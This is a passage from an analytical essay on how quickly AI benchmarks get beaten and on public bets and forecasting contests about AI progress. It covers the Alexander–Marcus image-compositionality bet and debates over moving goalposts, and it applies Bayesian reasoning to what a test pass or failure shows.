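ARC-AGI-2 is only 20 months old, so it is counted among the four tests at five months but not among the two at 24 months. The estimated typical lifetime is 24 months, when the surviving share first falls below half.

Changing the human baseline for one test changes the estimate a great deal. If we use the typical person's 53% on ARC-AGI-2, that test falls after about eight months, which brings the surviving share down to half. If we instead count only the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, no test falls before 24 months. Four tests are too few for a precise estimate, but even with forty, people would still disagree about what counts as human performance.

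Deveci and Ataman's survey of 52 benchmarks allows a rougher estimate from a larger sample. The 16 benchmarks released in 2024 were about 8 to 20 months old when the survey's data ended, and models had scored above 80% on half of them. This suggests that models typically take a little over a year to reach 80% on a new benchmark. The group is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Models may also have scored close to 80% on some benchmarks from the start, so this is not the time they take to go from failure to success.

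The lifetimes of the ARC-AGI tests shrank from 79 months to 5, but some of that pattern is unavoidable, because a test released in March 2026 cannot yet have taken more than nine months to beat. A fair comparison would use the share of old and new tests beaten within their first nine months. ARC-AGI-3 was beaten in that time and ARC-AGI-1 was not, which is some evidence of faster progress, but two tests can't establish a trend.

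### Which tests get counted

These lifetimes describe tests that somebody chose to build and that others chose to use, and both choices tend to make them shorter.

Designers usually aim just beyond what current models can do. Epoch AI says on its *SimpleBench* page that the questions were meant to be difficult for the models of the time, and ARC Prize writes that its tests must advance as AI does. Kelly and colleagues likewise chose questions for Humanity's First Exam partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising. Models need to improve only modestly to pass such a test, so we should expect it to last a shorter time than a task picked at random from everything that models fail.

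Designers also tend to keep questions that they know people can answer. ARC Prize dropped puzzles that too few people had solved, so a small group of ordinary people can solve every puzzle in its tests. That makes sense when comparing people with machines, but it means that past benchmarks provide little evidence about how long harder problems last.

Tests that look hopeless for years attract little attention. A developer gains nothing by announcing a score of 0%, and researchers can't use such a test to compare models. There are exceptions, such as ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles from 2025 designed to be impossible for the models of its time. Deveci and Ataman include it, but they counted only benchmarks that three large developers had reported. Akhtar and colleagues also took most of their benchmarks from developers' reports, and required each of those benchmarks to appear in at least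 five reports. They had to leave out BIG-bench because it lacked suitable leaderboard data. Both surveys would probably miss an obscure test that models have failed for a decade.

Popularity can also shorten a test's life because developers may train their models for it. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra partly by saying that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3", so doing well on such a test has commercial value. Developers can train for a test without seeing its hidden questions by writing thousands of similar puzzles or games.

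It is hard to say how large this effect is. Akhtar and colleagues found that, after allowing for a benchmark's age, neither how often it was cited nor how often it appeared in developers' reports was significantly related to saturation. But they studied only 60 benchmarks, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They cite one clear case, SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. OpenAI concluded that scores on it increasingly reflected whether models had seen the same software projects in training. It also found that some of the benchmark's checks rejected fixes that worked. Familiarity was raising scores while faulty marking held them down, so a plateau would not show that models had reached the limit of their ability.

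The 89% in Deveci and Ataman's oldest group is a reasonable base rate for forecasting a new benchmark only if large developers are likely to adopt that benchmark. It is much less suitable for a failure that a critic has found in ordinary use, because it is possible that nobody will ever turn that failure into a benchmark or train a model to overcome it.

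## Bets and forecasts about which tests would fall

Surveys of benchmarks review tests that people already know about. In a bet, both sides must agree on the test and the passing mark before anyone knows the result, so neither can pick a test to suit the outcome. Memory is a poor substitute for a recorded bet, because people tend to forget their doubts about things that later happened and seldom mention their own wrong predictions.

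Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, judged from conversations that most machine-learning researchers would have underestimated recent progress even more than the forecasters he had paid, but he had no registered predictions to check this against (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). A year later he had some, and found that the experts who had written down numbers did better than generalist forecasters (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). He thinks this was partly because better-informed experts are the ones who register forecasts, and partly because people try harder when they have to commit to a number.

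A prediction is easier to score when it comes with a probability. For each of five kinds of task, *Hurtling through 2026* named one thing that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the five easier things and one of the harder ones, so the score can show whether the predictions were too optimistic or too pessimistic. One of them still proved harder to judge than its writer had expected.

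### The image bet

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when the lipstick was supposed to be on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, here the ability to combine the parts of a scene as the prompt specifies. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A commenter, Vitor, thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general intelligence, and offered to bet.

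Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms. They chose five pictures:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- in digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- in 3D, an astronaut in space with a fox that is wearing lipstick
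- in pixel art, a farmer with a red basketball inside a cathedral

Under the bet, the best image model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement. Robots could stand in for people because some models of the time refused to draw people.

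| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 claimed, 1 granted | Alexander, then outside raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Outside raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, looking back in 2025 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

For the bet in the second row, Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* counted Imagen's cat, llama and basketball pictures as successes. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to mark the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the llama, because the supposed bell looked more like a globe, and none thought the last robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

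He had also been stricter with the older model. He failed DALL-E 2 on the basketball prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, but accepted Imagen's robot farmer even though it barely resembled a farmer. Surge AI showed 20 workers both models' images for the same prompts without saying which was which, and the workers slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on that prompt. Although the wording of the bet was agreed in advance, he had a stake in the result and read it generously, which is why such a bet also needs an independent judge.

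Alexander won the bet, but his original guess of "a few months" was wrong. Nineteen months later, the raters still counted only two prompts as successes. People betting on prediction markets were also too optimistic, having put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%.

#### What ten attempts allow

The best-of-ten rule made the test much easier than it sounds. If a model draws a prompt correctly 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The table assumes the same success rate for all five prompts.

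| Correct images | At least one correct in ten | At least three prompts of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that got only one image in fifteen right would have had an even chance of winning, so the bet tested whether a model could draw these scenes occasionally rather than reliably. ChatGPT-4o far exceeded the terms by producing all five pictures on the first try. A model with a 20% chance of getting each picture right would do that about once in 3,000 attempts.

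### "I agree that Alexander won his bet"

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, where he conceded the bet but denied that it settled anything larger. Alexander had opened his post by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus objected that drawing five known scenes doesn't amount to mastery. He had thought it a "stupid bet" from the start, because a developer can always add training examples that deal with a specific, published problem.

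He then offered new examples of failure. One used a prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. ChatGPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

Marcus is right about the word "master", and Alexander's own post supports him. It ends with a more detailed prompt, about a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, that ChatGPT-4o couldn't get quite right. Alexander compares this to a person trying to hold too many details in mind after hearing them once. Marcus attributes it to inherent limits of language models. The pictures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

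Contamination explains less than Marcus suggests. He reports that the same model correctly drew a scientist balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee in a nightclub, a scene that was not among the published prompts. Under Alexander's post, a reader reported success with altered versions of two of Marcus's older examples, a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy.

#### Retests on newer image models

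A horse riding an astronaut had been Marcus's best-known example since 2022, when image models could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not the reverse. In June 2025, Marcus's *Image generation* found that Google's Imagen 4 still failed in all four attempts. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. This is a single picture that somebody chose to share, but it shows the relation that earlier models got backwards, and its prompt was harder.

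Marcus's own collaborator ran a more careful retest. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o 17 prompts that he had last tried in November 2024, allowing three attempts at each and describing the fault after every wrong image. Failures fell from 11 to 4 in eight months. The model could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but not an aeroplane with an eagle's wings instead of its own. Davis, who had once complained that Alexander retested only failures, included the six prompts that the model had previously got right, and it got all of them right again.

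*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, October 2026) comes closest to testing Marcus's larger claim on recent models. The researchers asked four image models, including GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, for scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders that obey stated rules, such as that every cube has a sphere behind it. Each model got one attempt per prompt. Two people marked every object in the images, and a logic program checked the rules. The best model satisfied 98% of the simplest rules about single objects but 53% of conditional rules relating several objects. Its accuracy was 84% when a prompt contained one rule and 20% when it contained several.

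Much of that last drop would happen even if extra rules didn't confuse the model. If it had an independent 84% chance of satisfying each rule, it would satisfy all six only 35% of the time. The measured figure is lower, but the margin of error is wide because the benchmark has only 25 solvable prompts with three rules and 25 with six. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would almost certainly win a bet on Alexander's terms, so someone could say either that it can draw such scenes or that it usually can't.

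New failures involving parts of objects were still easy to find in 2026. Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked for a spider missing its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, found wrong labels on a drawing of a bicycle and a derailleur stuffed into the back wheel of a tandem. He granted that the average person couldn't complete the tandem task either. The spider is the better counterexample because anyone can count legs.

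### Alexander's probabilities for 2030

Alexander had made broader predictions in 2022, when he turned down Marcus's bet about GPT-4. He gave five probabilities, two with a deadline of 2030 and three about whatever system people eventually agree to call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Prediction | Probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Almost certainly met in substance, though the wording requires Marcus's agreement |
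| Before 2030, a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might beat a ten-year-old | 66% | Open |
| AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, without deliberately added symbolic reasoning of the kind Marcus favours | 66% | Open |
| The same, without any other major change of method | 40% | Open, and the most doubtful |

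The second prediction sets two standards. The best models already make fewer mistakes than adults on Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, so they would probably beat a ten-year-old on many tests of this kind. It is less clear that they make "few or no" errors, as the car-wash question showed, and Alexander didn't say how many he would allow.

Each of the last three predictions includes the one before it, so their differences show how likely Alexander thought each route to AGI was. He gave 10% to some other line of research, 24% to deep learning with added symbolic systems, 26% to deep learning with some other big change, and 40% to deep learning with little change. He was therefore less committed to pure scaling than his reputation suggests. In the last category he allowed additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text, but he didn't list reinforcement learning that teaches a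 model to reason before answering. But he also allowed AGI to differ from the models of 2022 about as much as those differed from the AI of 2015, which is generous, since the transformer, the design behind GPT, dates from 2017.

### Marcus's predictions for the end of 2027

In his reply about the image bet, Marcus predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. With a year to go, *LogicVal* and the spider suggest he is on course to be right. He didn't define "easy", but his own search in July 2025 gives a usable measure. He needed less than an hour to find half a dozen failures that a teenager could recognise. He and Alexander could test the prediction properly by agreeing to repeat that search with a neutral judge.

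Marcus had been trying to arrange larger bets for years. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to a bet over the future of AI. Marcus did make a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

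Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

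With a threshold of eight, AI can fail only two tasks. If it did everything else, Brundage would need the judges to accept its work on at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks, and judging the first two is largely a matter of taste. The proof task is also strict, because a later amendment requires the system to translate proofs from all 20 papers it is given. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would translate all 20 only 36% of the time.

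Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so at face value the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. Marcus need only think it is below that, and the two added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds. Both promised to give their stakes to charity whoever wins, with the winner choosing where his own money goes, so neither saves money by winning.

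*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus with 54 participants, gave Marcus an 83% chance. Forecasters there put the chance of AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 at 99%, and of translating arbitrary proofs at 90%. They evidently expected AI to accomplish most of the individual tasks, but not eight of them within three years. The judges will rule on what AI can do at the end of 2027. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for Brundage on one task, although those games are much smaller than most commercial ones.

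### An economist's exams

After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his own six most recent midterms by January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan based his scepticism on a base rate, reasoning that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw no strong reason to exempt AI.

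GPT-4 came out about two months later. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He first suspected that his blog post had entered the training data. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes how he then tested it on an exam for a course he had never taught before. It scored 74 out of 90, the top mark. Memorised answers can't explain that result, and Caplan is unlikely to have graded too generously, since he had bet money against the AI.

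The bet covered six exams, so results on two didn't settle it. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the first exam himself and also gave it an A, but still wasn't sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win. A model with an 80% chance of an A on each exam would get at least five As out of six only about two times in three. But Caplan had allowed six years for a standard that a model met on both available exams within months. His 95% may be a fair figure for new technologies in general, but it was a poor guide to exam marks, which can rise a long way whether or not a technology lives up to its promoters' claims.

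### Contests and surveys with known results

Forecasting contests are better evidence than individual bets, which become famous partly because of how they turn out. Contest organisers publish every question along with its result.

In August 2021 Steinhardt opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The four were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a knowledge test; a test of recognising actions in videos; and a test of recognising pictures altered to mislead the program.

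The forecasters were badly wrong on MATH. The record stood at 6.9%, and they predicted 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%. They had not expected such a score until 2025, and even that forecast had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly bold. He had also paid a respected group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026. The 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast.

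The MATH result also depended on the deadline. Google's researchers released the 50.3% score on the day the question closed. If they had released it a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record was 69.6%, slightly lower than he expected, and the MMLU record was slightly higher. Both were well within his range. The professional forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

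Two later surveys covered newer tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an expert panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems.

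| Test and deadline | Median or group forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | Too low |
| Actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too low |
| Altered pictures, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
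| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench (computer security), 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Far too low |

In the last row, the median expert expected the score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

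In 2022 a larger tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
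| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their low forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from a general habit of underestimating new technology. Across all the questions scored so far, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

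### Do the errors run one way?

Of the 16 forecasts, 13 were too low, two of them only slightly. This count covers the ten tests in the first table, Steinhardt's two forecasts and the four tournament outcomes. The tendency is clear but weaker than it looks, because MATH and MMLU each appear three times, so one surprise can count more than once.

Forecasters tend to guess too low partly because these questions are about the best score by any system, and a record can't fall. If twenty groups work on a benchmark, one success is enough to raise the record, much as one good image in ten was enough for Alexander. A forecaster who thinks about how a typical model will do, or assumes that nobody will make a special effort, will guess too low. Some participants in the 2025 survey made the latter assumption about Cybench, expecting companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

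The largest forecasting errors, on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, came when scores were still low, which is also when fitted curves are least reliable. On SWE-bench Verified, the record was already about 72%. Forecasters expected it to keep rising almost to the maximum score, as records on other benchmarks had, but progress slowed before it got there.

Forecasts about AI's effects were too low in some cases and too high in others. The participants in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares later events with the predictions that 352 AI researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones, and judges that their overall sense of the pace was "just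 right".

Predictions of general intelligence have often been much too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that failed. Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as the ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

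Expecting AGI soon is largely unrelated to forecasting benchmarks accurately. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher scores than other respondents but were no more accurate. Someone who underestimated progress on MATH would have good reason to raise their next forecast for a mathematics benchmark, but much less reason to move their AGI date by the number of years they were off.

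## When changing the test is fair

A critic who raises the standard each time a machine meets it can never lose the argument. Many people accuse Marcus of doing this. In February 2025 a commenter on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* joked that he would one day complain that AI had solved only five of the six Millennium Prize Problems and needed a new approach for the last. The joke worked because these are among the hardest problems in mathematics, and AI seemed far from solving them. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

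### Marcus's defence

Marcus denies moving his goalposts. In 2022 he wrote that they were all in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, which went to press before either of them had heard of GPT-2. Elsewhere he dates his concerns to 2012 and some of the book's examples to the 1970s. One of the prompts that Alexander retested, about buying a top for a boy called Jack, came from a 1972 example by Eugene Charniak.

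On this account, individual prompts such as the cookie question were only samples. Marcus and Davis had sorted GPT-3's failures into six kinds: biological reasoning, physical reasoning, social reasoning, practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and non sequiturs. Marcus argued that what matters is whether the same kinds of failure recur, regardless of how a model answers particular prompts.

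That answers the charge of retreating, but it leaves the claim very hard to refute. The six kinds cover most everyday thinking, so almost any mistake fits one of them. Marcus also allowed that newer models might make fewer glaring mistakes per attempt, or that it might take three paragraphs to make them fail instead of one. If the error rate could fall from one in two to one in a thousand without affecting the claim, then no model could meet the standard, even though it hasn't changed.

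The usual reply is that if a weakness is lasting, it should be possible to build a benchmark that models keep failing. In 2023 the reader who had retested 15 old prompts on GPT-4 asked Marcus for new ones that would make GPT-4 look dumb and mostly still work on GPT-5. That was a reasonable request, though what happened with BIG-Bench Hard and SimpleBench suggests it would have been hard to meet. But a fixed list is a little unfair to Marcus, because developers can train on it. A better test would keep the same method of writing questions and have people write a new batch for each generation of models. Flat scores across the batches would support Marcus, while scores that rose to the human level would count against him, even if a determined critic could still find failures.

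Marcus did once name a test in advance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked for tasks that a future GPT-10 would do poorly if nobody added new ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. GPT-10 had to be just a bigger GPT-3, with "no extra bells and whistles". This condition fits his claim, which was about scale alone. Developers have since added reasoning training and are unlikely to build a GPT-10 without it, so this test may never happen.

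### Four ways to change a test

The clearest unfair move is to drop a stated criterion once a machine has met it. Hofstadter came close to doing this. He first expected that a world-beating chess program would need general intelligence, but was later unimpressed by Deep Blue. But dropping a criterion is reasonable if the person admits it was wrong and explains why, as Davis did with Winograd schemas.

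We can't tell whether someone has moved the goalposts without knowing what they said beforehand. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes three camps on the Turing test. Some people think language models have passed and infer that they show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and some think they haven't passed. Saying that a model passed without being intelligent moves the goalposts only if the speaker used to accept the test, and Levesque had rejected it years earlier.

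The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a proof to be something people can share, understand and, above all, gain insight from. The article's introduction calls this "a radical new definition". Mathematicians do want insight from proofs, but one can ask for it without redefining "proof" after the fact. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, similarly complains that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and has yielded no general lessons so far. But he accepts the result and calls it "truly, genuinely amazing".

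Replacing a test because it contains a shortcut is fair when somebody has demonstrated the shortcut, but suspecting one is not enough reason to discard the result. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test of whether a program can follow arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The program must choose which statement is consistent with this argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Google's BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they altered the questions to remove these cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

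Critics can also support an unchanged claim with new examples. The car-wash question of 2026 tests practical reasoning, which was on Marcus and Davis's list in 2020. New examples are unavoidable because old ones end up in training data. They mislead when critics report only the failures, or imply that one more failure means there has been no progress.

Finally, testers may raise the standard because they want to answer a different question. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from 2026, defends the ARC-AGI tests on these grounds. It draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a research programme "progressive" if changes to its theory yield new predictions, and "degenerating" if they only make the theory fit results it failed to predict. In a progressive case, astronomers who noticed that Uranus was off course calculated where an unseen planet must be, and found Neptune there. The essay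 counts ARC-AGI as progressive because Chollet began with an account of what intelligence is, namely efficiency in acquiring skills, and each version tests more of it.

The comparison with Neptune is too generous, because designers who aim just beyond current models already have good reason to expect those models to fail. Low first scores are therefore not much of a discovery. ARC Prize made a riskier prediction, that people would remain more efficient than models at the games in ARC-AGI-3. The prediction was wrong and ARC Prize said so, which is better evidence of fairness than the low scores at launch.

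### What a pass is worth

Marcus describes the failures of large models as "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider other approaches. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much evidence a result provides. Let *p* be someone's confidence before the test that a model understands, *a* the chance that it passes if it does, and *b* the chance that it passes if it doesn't. After a pass, the confidence should be

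*p* × *a* / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model understands, and that it would pass the test 95% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A pass then raises their confidence that it understands to 95%. If shortcuts let a model without understanding pass 60% of the time, a pass raises their confidence to only 61%. The table applies the same rule to failures, and adds cases in which some obstacle makes a model that understands fail 40% of the time.

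| Kind of test | Pass if it understands | Pass if it doesn't | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| With shortcuts | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| With obstacles | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| With both | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

A critic who discovers that models can use shortcuts to pass a test is right to treat a pass as much weaker evidence of understanding. But a pass is still some evidence unless the model was just as likely to pass without understanding as with it.

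A critic who counts every failure against a model but no pass in its favor is breaking a rule of probability, and so is an enthusiast who counts every pass and blames every failure on the prompt. The rule is that the average of someone's possible later confidences, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal their confidence before the test. Anyone whose confidence would fall after a failure must therefore let it rise after a pass, at least slightly. On the test with shortcuts, for example, someone at even odds should expect a pass 77.5% of the time, and the weighted average of their confidence after a pass and after a failure is 50%, where they started.

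People can follow the rule and still disagree. Someone who starts at 10% instead of 50% ends at 68% after a pass on the clean test, but at only 15% after a pass on the test with shortcuts. Further passes should bring the two people's estimates closer, but only if the tests have different weaknesses. Ten passes on independent tests of the kind with shortcuts would take someone from 50% to 99%. If the same shortcut explains all ten passes, that person should stop at 61%.

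The mathematical results of 2026 are a good case to try this on. In October, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) offered two explanations of OpenAI's new proofs. The system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever combination of synthetic training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no ability outside mathematics. The proofs are likely under both explanations, so they aren't enough to show which is right. Success in a field where no program can check the answers would favour the first. The proofs do count against Marcus's 2022 suggestion that newer models offered "just richer parroting" of more text.

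It also helps when people name a test in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that with earlier proofs, one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. According to Yudkowsky, the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign, which makes that explanation much harder to defend.

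### What a failure is worth

Developmental psychologists have long had to work out whether a failure means that an ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends their distinction between competence (what a creature knows) and performance (what it does). In experiments, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float without support, as if surprised, so they apparently know that it should fall. They still drop their toys, which can look like ignorance of gravity but is partly due to poor control of their hands.

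Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar was better evidence that chimpanzees lack language than their failure to speak.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. One of their examples is a WinoGrande question about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. An experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers chose "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Nobody had retrained it between the two answers, so the early mistake didn't show that it was unable to solve the problem.

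They also describe a comparison in which people seemed better than models at following grammar through nested clauses. The people had been given instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had been given none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Firestone proposes giving both sides the same constraints or adapting the task to each. The opposite error is to compare machines with an idealised person, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Anyone who cites the car-wash question as something every adult gets right makes this mistake, since more than a quarter of the people in one poll got it wrong.

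A critic's search for failures weakens the evidence further. A critic who tries 50 questions has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake by a model that is right 95% of the time. Suppose a model that understands is right that often, and the critic is certain to find a mistake by a model that doesn't understand. Learning only that the critic found a mistake should then lower someone's confidence that the model understands from 50% to 48%.

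Bowman (2021) makes a similar point in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* about test sets built from questions a chosen model gets wrong. If a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect enough of them to give it a score of zero, but that score wouldn't measure how often the model errs.

Bowman also found researchers using old failures to describe new systems. In 2017 two researchers added misleading sentences to reading passages, and the best program's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 another program scored 69 on the same altered passages, halving the error. Later papers still cited the original result as a weakness of current systems. Of ten sampled papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019. Half studied only BERT, which had failed a version of the Winograd test on which a newer model scored 96%.

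Some researchers play down what models can do in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. Bowman thinks this backfires, because a company that sees a system working well will stop listening to people who say it understands nothing, including when they warn about its biases. He also thinks society can't prepare for powerful systems if experts understate what current ones can do. Both are reasons to describe models accurately, and he is just as critical of hype.

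### Science, engineering and definitions

Whether a new test is fair also depends on what the argument is about. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker separates the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether making such models larger is the way to build better AI.

On the scientific question, Pinker saw no reason to keep one benchmark forever, since scientists always devise more sensitive tests as they learn more. He also had evidence that no test score could change. GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak quite well after three years. This is a good defence of Marcus and Davis as scientists. But someone who relies on it can't also use each new failure to predict what AI won't be able to do, because a machine may match human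 abilities by other means, as an aeroplane flies without flapping.

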